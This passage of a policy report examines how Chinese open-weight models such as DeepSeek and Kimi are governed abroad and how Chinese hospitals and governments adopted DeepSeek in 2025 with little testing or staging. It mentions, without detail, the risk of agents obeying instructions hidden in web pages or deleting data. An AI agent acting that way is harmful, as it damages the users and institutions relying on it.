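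So Beijing can reach an agent company abroad and undo a completed sale, but it used this power to control who owned Manus. Neither the order nor the published accounts of it mention any test of whether the agent might delete a customer's files or obey instructions hidden in a web page, and Manus kept serving foreign users throughout. Only foreign investment triggers this review, so if Meta had never made an offer, Manus could have carried on in Singapore without any Chinese check.

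### What reaches the user anyway

Some Chinese rules affect foreign users through the model itself. Labs generally train one model for both markets, and the effects of training it for the mainland's political tests may remain in the weights, as CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest. A host can try to remove them with further training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 300 topics that China censors. Most people who download a model won't retrain it, and those who never ask about Chinese politics have less reason to.

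The law of the user's country also applies, though mostly to services. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The authority disagreed and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. Italians could still download R1's weights and run the model themselves, because the order covered only DeepSeek's handling of data.

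The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever the developer is based and even if the weights are open. DeepSeek's reply to Italian regulators suggests that these requirements could be hard to enforce against a lab in Hangzhou.

American restrictions are narrower. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) points out that every limit Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. The defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. Sharma doubts that a general ban on downloads would be lawful. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering a trade blacklist for Moonshot. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad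 restrictions on open models.

Some American companies build on Chinese models. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The chairs of two House committees, who doubt that ordinary evaluations can clear Chinese models, reported on this kind of use in November 2026. The limits Congress has enacted on government purchasing don't stop private companies from building on these models.

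Foreign hosts can set their own conditions. *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (字母榜, 2026) reports that IBM has offered two models derived from R1 since February 2025, and that in August 2026 it signed a $240 million deal with Together AI, a hosting company that offers DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax models. The article also relays a Reuters report that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over Kimi K3. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 on their clouds. The parties hadn't settled how much data the clouds would share or how to audit the number of tokens K3 processed.

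That data could be useful for safety as well as billing, but the reported talks were about money. The American data company Databricks sets terms for its Kimi models that also protect Moonshot's business. Customers may not use the models to build competing AI systems or remove Moonshot's proprietary notices.

### Who does the four jobs for a foreign user?

The answer depends on whose computers the model runs on.

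| Job of staged release | The lab's own service (kimi.ai, Z.ai) | A copy on a foreign host | The user's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit early exposure | The lab, if it chooses | The host, if it chooses | Nobody |
| Teach the developer | The lab, in part | The host, and the lab if the host shares data | Hardly anyone |
| Keep the power to withdraw | The lab | The host | The user |
| Give society time to adapt | The lab, by giving notice | The lab, by delaying the weights | The lab, by delaying the weights |

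Companies could do most of this, but little requires them to. The AI Act's duties to test a model and report incidents come closest, but they don't require a lab to widen access in steps. Under Chinese rules, a lab can offer an API, website or app abroad without registering an export, as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains. AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer* entry lists no safety framework and no compliance with existing standards for the agent that Moonshot offered in 2025. Moonshot has since stated a limit on hacking ability, but only for its open weights.

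A lab should be able to learn the most from users through its own foreign service. Z.ai may use what individuals type to improve its services, but it promises not to use API customers' material this way without their consent. Companies reasonably expect that promise, but it means Zhipu may learn least from developers who build agents on its models, where a rare fault can do the most damage.

Z.ai also asks users to report flaws to the company and forbids them to publish what they find. This gives Zhipu time to repair its own service. But the same flaw may be in thousands of downloaded copies that Zhipu can't repair, and a researcher who found it through Z.ai would break the contract by warning the people who run those copies.

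## What happens when public bodies and companies adopt the models? DeepSeek in China in 2025

By early February 2025, two or three weeks after R1's release and despite the Lunar New Year holiday, the government of Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had connected the model to its systems. More than 20,000 civil servants could use it, according to Shenzhen Government Online, and the district added a DeepSeek assistant for businesses on the messaging app WeChat. Hundreds of hospitals, city governments and state companies followed that spring. Most of them installed the model for their own staff, so they didn't need the CAC's permission. Each could have started with a few users and could switch off its copy at any time. Few seem to have started small, and many hardly used the model after installing it.

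### Why it went so fast

Cloud companies made R1 easy to get. By 17 February, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, China's three telecom operators, Amazon and Microsoft were hosting it, according to S&P's Chinese ratings arm (2025), in *DeepSeek R1 来了，点亮数据中心行业新机遇*. Institutions that didn't want to send their data to a cloud could buy an "all-in-one machine", a server with the chips and the model already installed. Such a machine keeps sensitive data inside the buyer's network and spares the buyer from choosing and tuning hardware, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), in *大模型一体机应用研究报告*.

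Chinese state bodies had been waiting for a strong domestic model with public weights. Before DeepSeek, the best language models were either foreign or closed, which made adoption expensive or risky, as Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) points out. DeepSeek removed most of that problem.

Political pressure also drove adoption. China's leaders encouraged local governments to speed up their use of AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) reported that the Communist Party chief in Zhengzhou urged senior city officials to master models such as DeepSeek and use them to support decisions. Such pressure gives officials little reason to propose a six-month trial before adopting a model.

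### How many adopted it

There are several unofficial counts of adopters. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a count of governments by Zhiding, a technology think tank. *China's central SOEs forge ahead 'AI+' transformation* (Global Times, 2025) cites a newspaper's count of companies owned by the central government. For hospitals, Shen reports a figure in connection with an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, and The Wire China gives a later one. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals themselves.

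| Adopters | Count | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central state-owned enterprises | More than 20 | 24 February 2025 | Global Times |
| Provincial and city governments | 72 | Early March 2025 | Thome |
| Hospitals | At least 300 | Early March 2025 | Shen |
| Hospitals and clinics | More than 755 | May 2025 | The Wire China |
| Top 100 hospitals | 48, with 58 installations | June 2025 | Jiang and colleagues |

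The last row is the most reliable because it covers a fixed list of hospitals and the researchers recorded a source for each installation. But all the counts probably rest largely on announcements, so they may include models that nobody uses.

### A district office, a hospital and a power company

Futian, another Shenzhen district, introduced 70 DeepSeek-based "AI employees" in February 2025. They handled 240 administrative processes, according to Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China’s Cities Roll Out ‘AI Public Servants’*. For example, an official would upload the record of a case discussion, and the system would draft the administrative penalty within seconds. The district said the system corrected formats with more than 95% accuracy, and that accuracy in sorting the public's requests had risen from 70% to 95%.

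Each AI employee had a human "guardian", whom the district would hold accountable if anything went wrong. Gao Zeng, a Futian official, said the systems couldn't make decisions independently, Human Resources Online reported.

This settles who is to blame for mistakes, but it may not catch many of them. The district said that customised documents now took minutes instead of five days, and a guardian who read every draft closely would use up some of the time saved. The accuracy figures measure formatting and sorting, not whether a penalty was fair or lawful.

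In hospitals, doctors mostly used the model as an adviser. Of the 58 installations that Jiang and colleagues found, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis, 29 with clinical records, 28 with patients' appointments and 23 with recommending treatment or medicines. Fudan University Children's Hospital used DeepSeek to support clinical decisions and set up an evaluation framework to monitor it, but published no details of how this worked. Only one of the 48 hospitals reported a rule giving the physician final responsibility, though doctors at the others presumably remained responsible too.

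China Huaneng, a state-owned power company, finished installing DeepSeek on its own Chinese-made hardware on 15 February. It used V3, R1 and a smaller 70-billion-parameter model for different kinds of work, according to *五大发电集团接入DeepSeek* (2025), a report on the trade site Solarbe. Its assistant answered questions about company rules, drafted and proofread official documents, and summarised files. The employee who asked for a draft was presumably the main check on it, which is reasonable for a memo. But Huaneng was also working to connect the assistant to its business systems, where a mistake could matter more.

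Carmakers used DeepSeek both in sales and in their cars. FAW Toyota's sales company added it to its online customer service and telephone sales, according to the China Securities Journal (2025). Thome reports that BYD had introduced a driver-assistance system supported by DeepSeek in some of its cars by mid-February.

### What the law asks of an adopter

The Interim Measures exempt internal use, so Huaneng's assistant and a diagnostic tool for a hospital's own doctors need no filing. A hospital that lets patients chat with a filed model only has to register the application.

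As a result, a hospital has to register a chatbot that tells patients which department to visit, but not a tool that suggests diagnoses to their doctor. The rule makes sense if the aim is to control what the public reads, but it doesn't reliably identify the uses that could hurt someone.

Qian found only five AI medical assistants from public hospitals in registry records up to November 2025, along with seven customer service assistants from state-controlled banks. Yet 28 of the installations in Jiang and colleagues' sample were meant to coordinate patients' appointments, and six to educate patients. Staff may have operated some of these, and a supplier may have registered others in its own name. If that doesn't account for all of them, some hospitals were probably offering AI to patients without registering it.

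Other rules apply in particular sectors. China's 2022 rules on online medical consultations forbid hospitals to use AI to generate prescriptions automatically, but they don't stop a doctor from asking DeepSeek for a recommendation and then writing the prescription. Bruce Liu, a consultant in Beijing, told The Wire China that AI would support doctors or offer a second opinion but was "definitely not going to be driving the prescription". Software that helps with diagnosis can also fall under medical device rules. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, a legal study of hospitals' use of DeepSeek, analyses the official evaluation guidance for such software, among other documents.

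Jiang and colleagues think these rules leave a gap. The Interim Measures mainly regulate the companies that supply the technology and put few duties on the hospitals that use it. Jiang and colleagues want hospitals to be required to validate a model, keep monitoring it and publish the results.

### Did the hospitals test it first?

In late April 2025, four medical researchers, including Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua Medicine, asked in *JAMA* whether Chinese hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". Shen reports that they warned that the model's tendency to produce plausible but false statements could lead to "substantial clinical risk". A Taipei Times opinion column on the article (2025) says hospitals were also under pressure from social media to adopt the model.

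Wong later told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate, test and monitor a model in a hospital. Wong's greatest fear was that a tragic accident would destroy trust in medical AI and set it back by years. Wong wants hospitals to use AI, and has led work on a model that helps doctors detect an eye disease caused by diabetes.

The timing supports the researchers. The first of the top 100 hospitals installed DeepSeek on 10 February, and within a month 33 of these hospitals had 37 installations between them. The first study Jiang and colleagues found of how well DeepSeek performs in health care came out on 28 February, and only one more appeared before April.

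A hospital could have run its own tests, and some did. Only 21 of the 58 disclosures clearly mentioned an assessment before installation, and 13 gave results. None explained which cases the hospital had used or how it had calculated the score. The results that hospitals did publish look better than those of independent studies:

| Task | Accuracy reported by hospitals | Accuracy in published studies |
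|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90% to 100% | 62% to 89% against known answers; 76% to 93% as judged by experts |
| Recommending treatment or medicines | 85% to 95% | 64% to 87% |

Hospitals might have improved the model for their own work or chosen easier cases. None of the studies tested a system that a hospital had installed, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. It does show that a hospital's own figure isn't sufficient evidence.

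The studies weren't very strong either, since half of them used 21 cases or fewer. A model that gets 19 of 21 cases right scores about 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%. A hospital would need a much larger trial to know whether the model was good enough.

Hospitals may have tested more than they disclosed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but think too little time passed between R1's release and most installations for a thorough assessment. They studied only the best hospitals and suspect that the rest did worse.

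The main advantage of running a private copy is control over the data. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes local installation as inherently reducing the risk that patient data will leak. This is true of leaks to an AI company, but the hospital then has to secure the server itself. In March 2025 China's national cybersecurity notification centre warned that the default settings of Ollama, a popular free tool for running models such as DeepSeek locally, could let outsiders use a model without a password. That same month, Thome found no widespread reports of AI causing failures in government services, though it was very early to look.

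### The guidelines of October 2025

The People's Zhongke research institute criticized local governments' use of DeepSeek in *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*. It counted more than 100 government units that had connected to DeepSeek. It said some had done so because others had, without working out what they needed, and some had spent a lot on computers that didn't suit the work. It also said a few had exaggerated their results, and it warned that a model could give citizens false answers about policy.

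On 10 October 2025, the CAC and the national planning agency published guidance that addresses most of these complaints. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) lists 13 uses, from answering the public's questions to disaster warnings, and sets conditions for them:

- For common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should use only market-tested models and services that have completed the filing.
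- County governments and those below them should, in principle, use the models of the government above them and not build their own.
- AI should only assist officials. Departments should show users a prominent warning about its limits and use measures such as human review to catch false answers.
- Departments should test a system thoroughly before launch, including its answers, the data connected to it and its vulnerabilities, and then monitor it while it runs.
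- Officials must keep state secrets out of models that aren't cleared for them.

The guidelines also tell departments to avoid "forced or ineffective usage" and the blind pursuit of technological leadership. These warnings seem to describe how public bodies adopted DeepSeek in spring 2025.

Under the first condition, a government office is now supposed to choose a filed model even for an internal drafting tool. The office may not learn much from the filing about the copy it runs, because one filing can cover several models and a downloaded copy lacks the developer's filter.

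Sharing one provincial model among many counties should save money and make testing easier, since the province probably has more experts. The province can also fix or switch off a single system quickly, but a fault in it can reach every county at once. A province could reduce that risk by giving the model to two or three counties first.

The guidelines call for testing before launch and monitoring after it, but they don't require a limited trial in between. They do encourage departments to explore typical uses and then promote the ones that work, which is a loose form of staged adoption. The document is a reference for officials with no penalties of its own, and it came out eight months after the rush to adopt the models began.

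### How much did people use it?

By the summer of 2025, the market for all-in-one machines had cooled. In *The latest notes on DeepSeek’s all-in-one machine*, Zhao (2025) asked many people in the industry whether customers were coming back. Only one leading vendor had made repeat sales, selling two machines to a research institute. A salesperson said that enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day in March to little more than ten a day from April. One dealer had sold 20 or 30 machines in the first half of the year and knew of only one that was really being used, by a trading company that ran its own model on it.

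Many buyers wanted to be able to say that they had DeepSeek. Even the leading hardware makers sold supporting software with only 10% to 20% of their machines. In a large hospital, a machine might not be able to serve enough doctors at once, while a small hospital's computer systems might be too old to connect to it. Vendors also advertised that an application worked with their machines about a month before it did.

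Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, concluded in ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* that headlines had greatly exaggerated the spread of DeepSeek. His evidence comes mainly from people who sell hardware, so it would miss institutions that rented the model from a cloud company or ran it on servers they already had. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that doctors were widely consulting DeepSeek in all 755 hospitals.

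A survey of medical staff supports the same conclusion. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, questioned 571 people at 102 institutions. About 43% said their institution had installed DeepSeek, but 80% of all respondents had never used it to help write clinical records. Even if every user worked at an institution with DeepSeek, about half the staff surveyed at those institutions had never used it for this. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and online platforms, so the sample may not represent Chinese medical staff. Respondents may also have used DeepSeek for other tasks, such as diagnosis.

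Light use limits the harm a bad model can do, much as a small first stage of a release would. But an institution learns little from an idle machine, and it may expand its use later without having found the problems. National policy encourages wider use. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI+ Initiative" made widespread adoption the central aim of AI policy, as Luong describes, and The Wire China reports that health authorities want AI diagnostic tools throughout primary care by 2030.

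Futian's cautious arrangement changed quickly. In March 2026 the district launched a second version of its AI employees, built on the OpenClaw agent. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) credits it with "autonomous decision-making", which Gao had said the first version lacked. The guardians may still be in place, but checking an agent that plans and carries out its own steps is a different job from reading a draft. Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw in government offices in 2026 because they feared it could delete data.

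### Where adoption went in steps

The clearest example of staged adoption is WeChat, a consumer internet company's app. According to Shine, WeChat announced a "gray-box test" of DeepSeek on 16 February 2025. In Chinese software companies, a gray test usually means giving a new feature to some users first, so that the company can watch for problems and stop. WeChat was used to releasing features this way, and it risked losing some of its very large number of users if a release went badly.

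A few public bodies were careful too. A surgeon in Shenzhen said a memo at her hospital had introduced DeepSeek for research first, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Shenzhen's city government said it had tested the model rigorously before using it, and it kept a professional team available around the clock, according to Thome. Both precautions are useful, but Sixth Tone reports that the city launched services across all its districts and departments at the same time.

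Longgang deployed DeepSeek to more than 20,000 civil servants and Futian applied it to 240 processes, apparently without a publicly reported smaller stage first. Most of the top hospitals that adopted DeepSeek reported neither a test nor a trial. Some of them may have started with one department, since a few installations were for a single specialty such as oncology or urology, but 41 of the 58 installations had no stated specialty.

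A staged rollout would have been easy for these institutions in one respect, because nobody else can change a model once a hospital has downloaded it. The hospital's doctors use the same version that it tested, while an app that calls a model through a company's API may not have that assurance. The hospital can add departments one at a time and go back to its old procedures if something goes wrong. But it has to install corrections itself, and DeepSeek doesn't learn from the model's mistakes unless the hospital reports them.

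Patients can also keep using DeepSeek on their phones after a hospital switches off its own copy. One doctor was angry when a patient used DeepSeek to question a treatment, but then checked the guidebook and found that it had changed and that the patient was right that time. But the hospital can't test or withdraw the app on a patient's phone.

The biggest loss was probably the chance for institutions to learn from one another. Hospitals adopted DeepSeek at different times, which could have worked like a staged release if the early adopters had published their errors. Only five of the 58 disclosures named any risks and countermeasures, so a hospital that installed the model in May could learn little from one that had installed it in February.
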